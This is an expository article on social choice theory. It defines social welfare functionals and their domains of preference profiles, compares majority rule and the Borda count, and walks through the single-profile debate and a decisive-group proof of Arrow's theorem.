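# Social welfare functionals and their domains of preference profiles

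## Profiles, social orderings and the rules that connect them

A social welfare functional is a rule that takes one ranking of a set of alternatives from each member of a group and returns a single ranking for the group. The alternatives can be tax rates, candidates for an office, distributions of goods or possible responses of an AI system. Such rules are the main subject of social choice theory, the part of economics and philosophy that studies how many people's preferences, votes or judgments can be combined into a collective one. The field's questions go back to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who defended rival voting methods in eighteenth-century France. The modern theory began around 1950, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could satisfy a short list of conditions, instead of examining methods one at a time. Le Breton and Weymark (2002)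 point out in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* that the answer depends on the rule's domain, the set of combinations of individual rankings for which the rule must return a result.

### Orderings and profiles

Take a finite group of individuals, numbered 1 to n with n at least 2, and a set X of alternatives. Individual i's preferences form a relation Rᵢ, where "x Rᵢ y" means that i considers x at least as good as y. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, his article of 1950, imposed two axioms on such a relation:

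- Completeness: for all x and y, x Rᵢ y or y Rᵢ x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x Rᵢ y and y Rᵢ z, then x Rᵢ z.

A relation that meets both axioms is an ordering. If x Rᵢ y but not y Rᵢ x, i strictly prefers x to y, written x Pᵢ y. If both hold, i is indifferent between them, written x Iᵢ y. A strict ordering has no ties, so a string of letters is enough to describe it. For example, abc means that a is first, b second and c last.

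An ordering does not show how strongly a person prefers one alternative to another. Someone who slightly prefers a to b and someone who would give up a year's income to get a instead of b both contribute the same ranking, "a above b". Arrow deliberately left strength out because he assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense that matters for welfare economics. Rules that use numerical utilities need separate definitions, which come later.

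Arrow placed no restriction on the reasons behind an ordering. One person could rank states of society by his own relative income, and another by how equal everyone's incomes are. Arrow separated a person's tastes (the ranking by direct personal consumption) from their values (the ranking that also reflects general standards of equity), and he took values as the input to social choice. He conceded that many people would want to disregard preferences about matters that are none of the holder's business, but argued that a formal theory cannot distinguish a dislike of factory smoke over one's own land from a distaste for other people's religion on another continent. Deciding which preferences count is a value judgment that has to be made before the profile exists.

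A preference profile is a list (R₁, …, Rₙ) with one ordering for each individual, and the position in the list shows who holds which ordering. Three alternatives have 6 strict orderings. Allowing ties adds 7 more, for a total of 13: three with two alternatives tied for first, three with two tied for last, and one with all three tied. Three people can therefore form 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 strict profiles, or 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles if ties are allowed. With ten alternatives, each person has 3,628,800 possible strict orderings.

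### The functional as a map

Let 𝓡 stand for the set of all orderings of X and 𝓡ⁿ for the set of all profiles. Choose a nonempty subset D of 𝓡ⁿ. A social welfare functional on preference profiles is a map

F : D → 𝓡.

For every profile in D, F returns exactly one ordering of X, called the social ordering. F is undefined outside D. The symbols R, P and I without a subscript refer to the social ordering, so x P y means that society ranks x strictly above y.

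The lecture notes *Social choice* use the Associated Press college football poll as an example. X is the set of college teams, and the individuals are the sportswriters who vote. Each writer submits a ranked list every week, and an algorithm combines the lists into one national ranking. Writers change their lists from week to week, so the algorithm has to work for whatever lists they submit.

F is a map, not a procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* makes this point about aggregation rules in general. One can picture F as a table with a row for each profile in D and a social ordering at the end of each row. Two procedures that fill in the table identically define the same functional, however different their instructions are. Majority rule for two people and majority rule for three are different functionals, because their tables have different rows. With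 three people, three alternatives and all 2,197 profiles in D, each row can end in any of 13 orderings, so there are 13 to the power 2,197 possible tables, a 2,448-digit number. Almost all of them are absurd, and conditions on F are a way to discard the absurd ones without inspecting each one.

Writers differ on whether the output must be an ordering. The notes *Social choice* allow F to return any relation on X, complete and transitive or not, and call F "rational" only if it always returns an ordering. Le Breton and Weymark require an ordering by definition, as does the map F : D → 𝓡 above. Under this stricter definition, whether a rule such as majority voting is a functional depends on D.

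### One object, several names

Arrow called F a "social welfare function" in both his 1950 article and his 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*. Economists already used the term for a function that, according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, Abram Bergson introduced in 1938 and Paul Samuelson elaborated in 1947. A Bergson-Samuelson function ranks the alternatives for a population whose preferences are given. In the usual textbook form, it assigns one number to each list of the individuals' utility levels. It need not specify how the ranking should change if people's preferences changed, whereas Arrow's F does. Arrow described his own function as, in effect, a method of choosing which Bergson-type function applies, though he thought the formal difference between the two was not very important.

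In 1970, Amartya Sen replaced the individual orderings in Arrow's framework with numerical functions. Sen's "social welfare functional", as described in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002), takes a list of numerical functions on the alternatives, one for each individual, and returns a social ordering. A functional is a map whose inputs are functions. Each numerical function determines an ordering, but many different functions determine the same one, so Sen's map can use all the information that Arrow's can and more, except for the rare orderings that no numerical function represents.

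The graduate textbook of Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, *Microeconomic Theory* (1995), then used Sen's term for both maps. Sungmin and Daisy reproduce its definitions in *Micro Qualifer Notes*. In chapter 21 of the textbook, a "social welfare functional (or social welfare aggregator)" assigns a rational (complete and transitive) preference relation to any profile of rational individual preference relations in an admissible domain. In chapter 22, the term also covers the map from profiles of utility functions. The chapter *Social Welfare Functions* keeps the older division and treats Bergson-Samuelson functions, Arrovian functions and Sen's functionals as three separate approaches. The textbook's usage is more convenient, as long as "on preference profiles" or "on utility profiles" is added wherever the difference matters.

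### Ranking everything or picking a winner

A social choice function assigns a chosen alternative to each profile, whereas a social welfare functional assigns an ordering of all the alternatives. Any functional on a finite set of alternatives yields a choice rule that selects the top alternative in the social ordering, or several if they tie. A choice rule does not generally determine a functional, because if we know only that b wins among a, b and c, the social ordering could be bac or bca.

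Arrow wanted the full ordering because a community often does not know in advance which alternatives will be available when it has to choose. Once it has ranked them all, it can take the highest-ranked available alternative each time. If it had a rule that selected only a winner, it would have no guidance when that winner was unavailable.

### Four conditions on a functional

**Weak Pareto.** For every profile in D and all x and y, if x Pᵢ y for every individual i, then x P y. For example, if all five members of a council rank a library above a car park, the social ordering ranks the library above the car park. If even one member is indifferent between them, the condition does not apply. Strong Pareto covers this case by requiring x P y whenever nobody ranks y above x and at least one person ranks x above y. In 1950 Arrow derived weak Pareto, rather than assuming it, from independence and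 two other conditions: that a rise of x in people's orderings never lowers x in the social ordering, and that no pair's social ranking is fixed regardless of people's preferences.

**Independence of irrelevant alternatives** requires that, for all x and y and any two profiles in D, if each individual ranks x and y the same way in both profiles, then the social ranking of x and y is the same in both. For example, a voter who moves c from last place to first, and changes nothing else, cannot alter the social ranking of a and b.

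**Non-dictatorship.** There is no individual d such that, for all x and y and at every profile in D, x P y whenever x P_d y. If the social ordering is always individual 1's ordering, individual 1 is a dictator, but not if that ordering is used only to break ties left by the others' preferences. The definition concerns only the dictator's strict preferences, so other people's preferences may determine the social ranking of alternatives between which the dictator is indifferent.

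**Anonymity.** If one profile in D is a rearrangement of another, F returns the same social ordering for both. For example, the social ordering stays the same if Ann and Bob exchange ballots. Anonymity is normally a stronger condition than non-dictatorship. If Ann were a dictator and disagreed with Bob about x and y, exchanging their ballots would reverse the social ranking of the pair, which would violate anonymity. So an anonymous rule has no dictator, provided D contains both a profile with such a disagreement and the profile that results from the exchange. The converse is false. A committee of three in which the chair has two votes and the others have one each has no dictator, but it is not anonymous.

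Independence is the condition that people dispute most. It constrains how the output may change when the input changes, so it can only fail across a pair of profiles, whereas weak Pareto can fail at a single profile. Arrow defended independence with the case of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He argued that striking the dead candidate's name from every list should give the result that the remaining names would have produced anyway. He then showed that a voting method common in clubs fails this test. Three voters rank four candidates, and a candidate gets 4, 3, 2 or 1 points for first, second, third or fourth place. Two voters submit xyzw and the third submits zwxy, so x wins with 10 points and z has 8. If y, whom every voter ranks below x, is deleted and the remaining three candidates are scored with 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie at 7.

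That example removes an alternative, whereas the condition above keeps X fixed and varies the profile. The same ballots can be adapted to fit the condition. If y stays in the race but the first two voters move it to the bottom, submitting xzwy, then x and z now tie at 10 points each, even though no voter has changed how they rank x against z.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs. Sophists, Economists and Calculators* also makes a serious case against the condition, using the biblical story in which two women claim one child and King Solomon proposes to cut the child in half. The true mother would rather let her rival raise the child than see it die, while the rival would rather see it die. Solomon awards custody based on that difference, so the women's rankings of a third outcome, the divided child, help to decide between the other two. Independence rules this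 out. The essay concludes that wise social choice cannot be a computation from a profile at all, which seems to go further than the example. A functional free of independence could favour whichever claimant ranks the child's death last, so the story counts against independence as a universal requirement. The essay also lists the reasons that Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green give for keeping independence: its direct normative appeal, the convenience of deciding one question without first settling all others, and the incentive it gives people to report their preferences truthfully. The incentive argument has some force, as the Borda count below illustrates.

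### Majority rule and the Borda count

Majority rule ranks x at least as high as y when at least as many individuals find x at least as good as y as the other way round:

x R y if and only if |{i : x Rᵢ y}| ≥ |{i : y Rᵢ x}|.

Majority rule compares each pair of alternatives separately and ignores voters' names, so it satisfies independence and anonymity. Weak Pareto follows immediately. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with only two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that is defined for every profile of votes, treats voters alike, treats the two alternatives alike, and responds positively to changes of vote, so that one voter's switch is enough to break a tie.

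The Borda count gives an alternative one point each time an individual ranks it above another alternative, and orders the alternatives by total points. With three alternatives and strict orderings, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses 3, 2 and 1 instead, which raises every total by the number of individuals and doesn't change the ranking. Since totals are numbers, the Borda count always produces an ordering, possibly with ties. It satisfies anonymity and weak Pareto. If everyone ranks x above y, each individual ranks x above y itself and above everything they rank below y, so x gets more points than y from every individual.

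Two small profiles show how the rules behave. In the cycle profile, three people have the orderings abc, bca and cab. In the five-person profile, three people have abc and two have bca. The table gives the votes on each pair.

| Pair | Cycle profile | Five-person profile |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 2 to 1 | 3 to 2 |
| b against c | 2 to 1 | 5 to 0 |
| a against c | 1 to 2 | 3 to 2 |

At the cycle profile, a majority prefers a to b, a majority prefers b to c, and a majority prefers c to a. The majority relation is complete but not transitive, so it is not an ordering, although each of the three people has transitive preferences. There is also no majority winner, since every alternative loses to another. Condorcet described this majority cycle in 1785. Arrow opened his 1950 article with the same three orderings, taking disarmament, cold war and hot war as the alternatives. He saw the same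 pattern in Congress, where the options were no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools. The Borda count does produce a social ordering at this profile, but it is a three-way tie, because each alternative has one first place, one second and one last, and so scores 3.

At the five-person profile both rules return strict orderings, and the orderings differ. Majority rule gives abc: a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c unanimously. The Borda totals are

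- a: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6
- b: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7
- c: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

so the Borda count gives bac. The totals are also sums of entries in the table. Alternative b has 2 votes against a and 5 against c, which makes 7; a has 3 and 3. Each alternative takes part in ten individual comparisons (five people, two opponents), so the same scores as average shares are 0.6 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.2 for c. Majority rule only asks who won each pair, whereas the Borda count adds up the margins, and b's unanimous victory over c outweighs its narrow defeat by a.

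People can reasonably disagree about which answer is better. Three of the five people would choose a over b if those were the only options, which favors a. But two people rank a last and nobody ranks b last, which favors b. The orderings don't show whether those two care more about the matter than the other three do. The Borda count in effect uses the number of alternatives ranked between a and b as a proxy for intensity of preference, and that number depends on which other alternatives are on the list.

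The Borda count also violates independence here. Suppose the two people with bca swap their lower two choices and submit bac. All five still rank a and b as before, but the totals become 8 for a, 7 for b and 0 for c, so a moves above b. The three supporters of a can exploit the same effect from the original profile. If they pretend to hold acb, a's total stays at 6, b's falls to 4 and c's rises to 5, so a ranks first. Majority rule ranks a above b in all three profiles.

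Majority rule satisfies independence but sometimes fails to return an ordering, while the Borda count always returns an ordering but violates independence. Copying one person's ordering satisfies weak Pareto and independence but makes that person a dictator. Returning one fixed ordering regardless of preferences satisfies independence and anonymity but violates weak Pareto, because the ordering stays the same even when everyone disagrees with it. Arrow's theorem establishes that, with three or more alternatives and every logically possible profile in D, no functional satisfies weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship together. However, majority rule failed to return an ordering at only one of the two profiles above. Let D consist of the five-person profile and every profile obtained by reassigning its five orderings among the same five people. Majority rule returns abc at each of these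 profiles, so it is a functional on D, and it meets all four conditions. Nobody is a dictator, because each person holds bca at some profile in D, where society still ranks a above b.

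## What the domain is and why its size matters

A social welfare functional F must return an ordering and satisfy weak Pareto at every profile in its domain D, and it must satisfy independence for every pair of profiles in D. Adding a profile to D therefore adds requirements on F and removes none.

With three people and three alternatives, there are 216 strict profiles, and majority rule produces a cycle at 12 of them: the six ways of distributing abc, bca and cab among the three people, and the six ways of distributing acb, cba and bac. If D contains only the other 204 profiles, majority rule is a functional that satisfies weak Pareto, independence and anonymity. If we add the profile in which person 1 has abc, person 2 has bca and person 3 has cab, independence leads to a cycle. At some of the 204 profiles, as at the new one, persons 1 and 3 rank a above b and person 2 ranks b above a.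 Majority rule ranks a above b at those profiles, so by independence society must rank a above b at the new profile too. The same reasoning puts b above c and c above a. Therefore no functional on the larger domain satisfies independence and agrees with majority rule on the original 204 profiles.

Non-dictatorship is easier to satisfy on a larger domain, because a dictator has to prevail at every profile in D. It can therefore fail when D is very small. If D contains only the 13 profiles at which all three people share the same ordering, weak Pareto makes society follow every strict preference they share, so all three count as dictators. By contrast, a functional that satisfies weak Pareto, independence and anonymity on one domain still satisfies all three on any subset of it, because shrinking D only deletes rows from its table.

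### Conditions that compare profiles

Peter Fishburn distinguished intraprofile conditions, such as weak Pareto, from interprofile conditions, such as independence, which can fail only across several profiles. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, use this distinction to sort Arrow's conditions. If D contains only one profile, every F satisfies independence because there is no second profile to compare with the first. Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, call independence vacuous in that setting.

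For example, if D contains only the earlier five-person profile, with three people holding abc and two holding bca, the Borda count returns bac and satisfies weak Pareto and independence. There is no dictator, because the first three people prefer a to b and the other two prefer c to a, but the Borda count ranks b above a and a above c. If D also contains the profile at which the last two people hold bac, the Borda count violates independence, as before, although it still returns bac at the first profile.

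Dictatorship also means something different when the domain contains a single profile. A dictator is then anyone whose strict preferences society happens to share at that profile. Majority rule returns abc at the five-person profile, so each of the three people with abc is a dictator on this domain. Feldman and Serrano call such dictators innocuous.

### Product and non-product domains

Write Dᵢ for the set of orderings that individual i may hold. D is a product domain if it contains every combination that takes one ordering from each of these sets:

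D = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ.

A domain D is not a product if we can take a profile in D, replace one person's ordering with another that the same person holds elsewhere in D, and get a profile outside D. *Arrow on domain conditions* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2019) defines a social welfare function as having a product domain.

The unrestricted domain is a product in which every Dᵢ is the full set 𝓡. The sets can also differ between people. If Ann and Bob divide some goods and each cares only about their own share, Ann's admissible orderings differ from Bob's, but any of hers can occur alongside any of his.

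The 204 profiles without a majority cycle do not form a product domain. Each person holds each of the six strict orderings in at least one profile in D, so the product would contain all 216 profiles. The domain in which everyone has the same ordering contains 13 profiles, while the corresponding product contains 2,197. Arrow discussed this domain of shared orderings in his book as "the idealist position". According to Barberà and colleagues, he linked it to Rousseau's general will and Kant's moral imperative.

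A product domain restricts which orderings each person may hold, while a non-product domain can let every individual hold any ordering and still exclude some distributions of orderings across the group. The difference matters for proofs because they often change one person's ordering while holding the others fixed. On a product domain, the new profile is still in D as long as the new ordering is admissible for that person, but on a non-product domain it may not be.

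Arrow's theorem originally assumed, in 1951, only one free triple, meaning three alternatives that individuals can order in every possible way. Julian Blau showed in 1957 that this was not enough when there are more than three alternatives, and repaired the result by requiring every triple to be free. Arrow's 1963 edition assumed an unrestricted domain, which admits every profile. This is more than the theorem needs, but it has become the standard assumption.

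### The case for admitting every profile

One argument starts from the timing of the choice:

1. A group chooses its rule before it knows its members' preferences, and keeps the rule for many decisions.
2. At that point, it cannot exclude any profile.
3. If a profile outside D arises, the rule gives no answer.
4. The group should therefore choose a rule whose domain contains every profile.

The first premise fits constitutions and voting procedures, which, as d'Aspremont and Gevers observe, last longer than ordinary legislation. It fits less well when an economist evaluates one policy after surveying the people it affects. The second premise is doubtful, since a group that cannot predict its profile may still know that some profiles are very unlikely. Adding a fallback to get around the third premise, such as using the Borda count when majority rule produces a cycle, creates a functional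 on the larger domain. This combination of majority rule and the Borda count violates independence, because it ranks all three alternatives equally at the cycle profile but ranks a above b at other profiles with the same individual rankings of a and b.

A second argument, based on respect for people's views, is that a collective procedure should not disregard a ranking because of its content, and that leaving a ranking out of D does this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an unrestricted domain as a requirement to cope with any level of pluralism. Similarly, d'Aspremont and Gevers think that nobody can filter individual preferences in political decisions.

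These premises support allowing each person every ordering, but that does not require an unrestricted domain. The 204-profile domain allows every ranking for each person and still excludes certain combinations. Allowing every combination requires a further premise, that whether a person's ranking is admissible must not depend on what others submit. This is hard to deny for an election, where it would be absurd to tell the last voter that they can't submit cab because others have already chosen abc and bca. The second premise is weaker outside elections, because an economist who leaves a ranking out of a model may only be predicting that nobody holds it.

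### Known structure and filtered preferences

The first reply to these arguments is that preferences often have a known structure. Arrow himself examined three cases: consumers who care only about their own goods, voters whose preferences are single-peaked (they judge options by their distance from a favourite point on a shared line), and groups with a common ordering. But any guarantee about the rule then holds only on D, and a single voter who departs from the pattern may put the profile outside it. A restriction can also be true but useless. Selfishness is a standard assumption about consumers, yet Barberà and colleagues report that Arrow's dictatorship result still holds on many economic domains of this kind, and that the rules that avoid it are mostly unattractive because they keep partial dictators.

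The other reply is a moral one, that preferences should perhaps not count when people want an outcome because it hurts someone else or because they have the facts wrong. d'Aspremont and Gevers leave room for this when the task is ethical evaluation instead of political decision. A private citizen asking which policy is best for everyone can replace each person's stated ranking with another appraisal of how that person fares, based for instance on life expectancy or opportunities. Public officials fall between these two cases. Bergson thought that an official's one aim should be to implement other citizens' values, which leaves the official little authority to change them.

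The drawback is that others need not agree with the observer's choices, as d'Aspremont and Gevers concede, so part of the disagreement that the functional was meant to resolve comes back before anyone can apply it. Correcting for misinformation also requires somebody to work out what people would prefer if they had the facts, such as whether a voter who prefers a dam to a levee because of false flood figures would still do so with the right ones. The corrected profile may be no easier to aggregate. Three benevolent, well-informed people can still hold the rankings abc, bca and cab, which together produce a majority cycle even though none of them is defective.

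### The single-profile dispute

The most drastic restriction leaves only the profile people actually have. The British economist Ian Little used this idea against Arrow in 1952. Bergson and Samuelson also denied that Arrow's theorem applied to their field, because their function need not connect the social rankings for different sets of preferences. In 1967 Samuelson wrote that, of the 2,197 possible preference profiles for three people and three alternatives, Bergson needed one: "It could be any one, but it is only one".

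Sen used this sentence against Samuelson. If the profile could be any one, then Samuelson wanted an ordering for every possible profile, which is an unrestricted domain, but rejected any condition connecting the orderings at different profiles. Arrow made a similar point in 1983 and added that such consistency conditions gave the discussion its force. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree, and call the number of profiles a red herring.

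Other economists answered Samuelson by proving impossibility theorems for a single fixed profile. Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng did so in 1976, as did Robert Parks independently that year, followed by Robert Pollak in 1979 and Kevin Roberts in 1980. With only one profile, independence is vacuous, so these theorems need a condition that relates different pairs of alternatives within that profile. The usual choice is neutrality, which requires that if each individual ranks x against y exactly as they rank z against w, then society must rank x against y as it ranks z against w. This is stronger than treating alternatives alike in May's sense, because society must treat two pairs the same way even if they occupy very different positions in people's orderings.

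Feldman and Serrano give a short proof for two people. In its smallest case, person 1 ranks the alternatives abc, from best to worst, and person 2 ranks them cab. Both rank a above b, but they disagree about a and c, and about b and c. The proof assumes that the social ranking is an ordering and satisfies weak Pareto and neutrality.

- By weak Pareto, a P b.
- Suppose a P c. Person 1 has prevailed over person 2's opposition. The two people are divided over b and c in the same way, so neutrality gives b P c. The social ordering is abc, and person 1 is a dictator.
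- Suppose c P a. By the same argument c P b, so the social ordering is cab and person 2 is a dictator.
- Suppose a I c. Neutrality gives b I c, and transitivity then gives a I b, which contradicts a P b.

There are no other possibilities, so one of the two people is a dictator. Without neutrality, the social ordering could also be acb. This ordering respects the unanimous preference for a over b and agrees with each person on one of the two pairs they dispute. It is also the Borda ordering, with 3 points for a, 2 for c and 1 for b.

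With three or more people, this much disagreement is no longer enough. Feldman and Serrano give an example with the orderings abcd, cabd and acdb, where majority rule returns acbd, satisfies neutrality and has no dictator. If the third person swaps a and b, giving bcda, majority rule cycles. Their general theorem assumes more varied preferences and a stronger form of neutrality. Under this condition, if x has at least as much support against y as w has against z, and no more opposition, then x must do at least as well against y as w does against z.

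Single-profile theorems require within one profile the variety of preferences that Arrow required across profiles. Pollak assumed that every logically possible pattern of preferences over three alternatives occurs for some three of the actual alternatives. With strict preferences, Feldman and Serrano count 6 such patterns for two people and 36 for three, treating patterns that differ only in the names of the alternatives as the same. Parks needed at least 3ⁿ alternatives for n people, or 27 for three. Feldman and Serrano's weaker assumption holds in the ordinary three-person cycle, which has only three alternatives.

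### Samuelson's chocolates

Samuelson objected in 1977 that neutrality was far too close to the dictatorship result it was supposed to help prove. Suppose two people who both like chocolate are sharing 100 chocolates, and person 1 has all of them. Many people would think it better to give one to person 2. Person 1 loses by this transfer and person 2 gains, but the same is true of every further transfer. If society approves the first, neutrality therefore requires it to approve the rest, and person 2 ends up with all 100.

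Feldman and Serrano reply that society could refuse the first step and declare all divisions equally good, which is consistent with neutrality. They add that neutrality is hard to dismiss because majority voting and every other procedure that only counts who prefers what satisfy it.

The first reply works only because Samuelson's example has no waste. Suppose the pair can also throw chocolates away, and compare 50 each, 49 each, and all 100 for person 1. Both people prefer 50 each to 49 each, but they disagree about whether either is better than the third option. The two-person proof uses this same pattern, so a tie between the disputed options leads to a contradiction, and neutrality again produces a dictator. The second reply is stronger for elections than for dividing goods, where it matters how much each person already has. But Pollak noticed an awkward consequence even in politics. If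 some jurors can elect Smith over Jones as foreman when the others are opposed, they can also convict the defendant when the others are opposed.

The significance of the single-profile theorems also depends on what is wrong with a dictator at one profile. In the two-person example, a society that adopts abc agrees with person 1, but it might agree with person 2 if preferences were different. Feldman and Serrano answer that their assumptions exclude trivial cases, such as unanimous agreement, and that a dictator would be unacceptable at some other fixed profiles. But the second point relies on the comparison with other profiles that Samuelson had refused to make.

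### What ordinal preferences allow

Kemp and Ng first defended neutrality as reasonable, then as a way of expressing the idea that only individual orderings count, and in 1982 as a consequence of the assumptions welfare economists already made. Fleurbaey and Mongin found that the 1982 proof included a form of independence among those assumptions. They argue that an ordering of allocations can depend only on individual preferences, satisfy weak Pareto and still violate both neutrality and independence.

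Their example compares each person's share with a fraction of the total stock. Suppose Ann and Bob divide 10 loaves and 10 bottles of wine. The rule finds the fraction of the stock that each would consider exactly as good as their own share, and ranks allocations by the smaller fraction. Allocation x gives Ann 7 loaves and 6 bottles, leaving Bob 3 loaves and 4 bottles. Allocation y gives Ann 2 loaves and 6 bottles, leaving Bob 8 loaves and 4 bottles. Bob always values a loaf and a bottle equally, while Ann's tastes can vary.

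| Ann's tastes | Allocation | Ann's fraction | Bob's fraction | Smaller fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loaf is worth one bottle | x | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A loaf is worth one bottle | y | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A loaf is worth three bottles | x | 0.675 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A loaf is worth three bottles | y | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Society ranks y above x under the first tastes and x above y under the second. Ann prefers x and Bob prefers y in both cases, so the reversal violates independence. The rule uses how each person ranks their share against fractions of the stock, which is information about third alternatives, and never compares utilities. It also relies on the ethical judgment that the person with the smallest fraction has priority.

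Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that Samuelson was right about Bergson-Samuelson functions but defended them badly. He attacked neutrality but praised independence, which he did not reject for welfare economics until 1987. His chocolate example could not have exposed the problem with independence, because when there is only one good and everyone wants more of it, only one preference profile is possible and independence holds automatically.

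Arrow's view also shifted. In 1967 he called independence stricter than desirable, because preferences over unavailable alternatives might permit meaningful comparisons between people. By 1983 he accepted that non-dictatorial Bergson-Samuelson functions exist for every possible profile if they have to satisfy only the Pareto conditions.

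## Arrow's theorem when every profile is admitted

Arrow's theorem concerns a finite group of at least two people who rank at least three alternatives. If a social welfare functional on the unrestricted domain satisfies weak Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives, it has a dictator. This is false with only two alternatives. Majority rule then returns an ordering at every profile, and *Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory* (2013) describes a family of weighted voting rules that also work, in which each voter has a weight and society chooses "yes" if the weights of the "yes" voters add up to more than a fixed threshold. The difficulty arises with three alternatives because the verdicts on three pairs must then fit into one ordering.

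Arrow's 1951 version assumed only one free triple, and a small example shows why Blau had to correct it. Suppose people can order a, b and c in every possible way, but each person puts a fourth alternative, d, either first or last. Let society order a, b and c as person 1 does, and put d first or last as person 2 does. The result is always an ordering. Society always follows the same person's ranking of any given pair, so the rule satisfies independence and weak Pareto. Yet it has no dictator, because no one person decides every pair. The triple a, b, c is free, but a, b, d is not, since nobody can place d between a and b. Le Breton and Weymark call Arrow's error minor, and add that Blau's repaired version contained a redundant condition, as Arrow noted.

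### Decisive groups

The usual proof tracks which groups can determine how society ranks a pair of alternatives. A group G is decisive over the ordered pair (x, y) if society ranks x above y whenever every member of G does, whatever everyone else prefers. It is almost decisive over (x, y) if society ranks x above y whenever every member of G does and everyone outside G ranks y above x. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits the first notion to Arrow and the second to Sen.

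Being almost decisive is a weaker property than being decisive, although winning against unanimous opposition sounds harder. An almost decisive group is guaranteed to get x ranked above y only when everyone outside the group prefers y to x. Nothing so far prevents a rule from ranking x lower when outsiders start to support it.

Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive over every pair, and a dictator is a single person who is decisive over every pair. The proof gets from the population to the dictator by showing first that a group decisive over one pair is decisive over every pair, and then that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

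### From one pair to every pair

Suppose G is almost decisive over (x, y), and let z be any third alternative. To show that G is decisive over (x, z), take any profile at which every member of G ranks x above z. The outsiders may rank x and z in any order. Now use the first row of the table to construct another profile in which each outsider keeps their original ranking of x against z.

| To show that G is decisive over | Members of G | Everyone else |
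|---|---|---|
| (x, z) | x, then y, then z | y above both x and z |
| (z, y) | z, then x, then y | x below both z and y |

At the constructed profile:

- x P y, because G ranks x above y, everyone else ranks y above x, and G is almost decisive over (x, y).
- y P z by weak Pareto, because everyone ranks y above z.
- x P z by transitivity.

Everyone ranks x against z as they did at the original profile, so by independence x P z holds there too. We assumed only that G ranked x above z at the original profile, so G is decisive over (x, z).

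The proof for the second row is similar. Take any profile at which G ranks z above y, and let the outsiders keep their rankings of z against y. Weak Pareto gives z P x and almost decisiveness gives x P y, so z P y. Therefore G is decisive over (z, y).

We can thus replace either member of the pair with a third alternative, and repeated replacements reach every pair. Reversing the original pair takes three replacements, from (x, y) to (x, z) to (y, z) to (y, x). For example, if three council members can force a library above a car park when everyone else opposes them, they can force any option above any other, even when neither option is the library or the car park.

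### From a group to one person

Now suppose that G is decisive and has at least two members. Divide it into two nonempty parts, A and B, and let C be everyone outside G. C may be empty. Give the three groups these orderings:

- A: abc
- B: bca
- C: cab

This is the majority cycle again, with groups in place of individuals. A and B together make up G, and both rank b above c, so b P c. Society must also rank a against c.

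- If a P c, then A has prevailed alone, because B and C both rank c above a. By independence, A prevails whenever it ranks a above c and everyone else ranks c above a. So A is almost decisive over (a, c), and hence decisive over every pair.
- If society ranks c at least as high as a, then b P c and transitivity give b P a. Only B ranks b above a. So B is almost decisive over (b, a), and hence decisive over every pair.

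Either way, a smaller group inside G is decisive. Starting from the whole population of n people, we reach a decisive group of one after at most n − 1 such divisions. Its only member is a dictator, which completes the proof.

Under majority rule among three people, any two are decisive, but no one person is. Suppose persons 1, 2 and 3 hold abc, bca and cab. Persons 1 and 2 both rank b above c, so majority rule does too. A social ordering then requires that either person 1 prevails alone on a against c or person 2 prevails alone on b against a. Majority rule allows neither, so it cannot return an ordering. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) takes its title from the connection between this failure and Arrow's theorem.

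The word "dictator" suggests power, which the definition does not mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and copies whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three that votes by majority, his copied preference always gets two votes, so he is technically a dictator even though he only follows. This can happen only because Zelig's habit restricts the domain. On the unrestricted domain, a dictator also prevails at profiles where everyone else holds the opposite view, which makes the name more appropriate.

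### Which profiles the proof uses

Each profile constructed in the proof specifies how people rank three alternatives. The position of any fourth alternative makes no difference because, by independence, the social ranking of a pair depends only on how people rank that pair. So it is enough for every triple to be free, as Blau required. Le Breton and Weymark note that, with small changes, the proof also works when D contains all the strict profiles (those without individual ties) and no others.

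However, the proof requires profiles with majority cycles. For three people and three alternatives, it cannot divide a decisive group of two using only the 204 strict profiles without such cycles.

A domain can also have both free and non-free triples. Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2004), in *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments*, use a technique that Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite introduced in 1979. It applies the theorem within each free triple, then extends the result from pair to pair through overlapping free triples. In the example with person 2 in charge of d, no free triple contains d, so the technique cannot extend the result to pairs that include d.

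### When social indifference need not be transitive

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied a standard of individual rationality to a collective. In the second edition of his book, Arrow instead justified requiring a social ordering on the grounds that the final choice should not depend on the path taken to it. Majority voting fails this test at the cycle profile. If a first faces b, a wins and then loses to c, but if b first faces c, b wins and then loses to a.

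Charles Plott worked out this idea in 1973 and found that path independence does not require social preference to be an ordering. It is enough that social preference is complete and its strict part is transitive, even if indifference is not. For example, suppose society ranks x above y if everyone strictly prefers x to y, and otherwise treats them as tied. If two people hold the rankings abc and cab, society ranks a above b but ties c with both. This is not an ordering, but strict preference is transitive, and the rule satisfies weak Pareto and independence and has no dictator.

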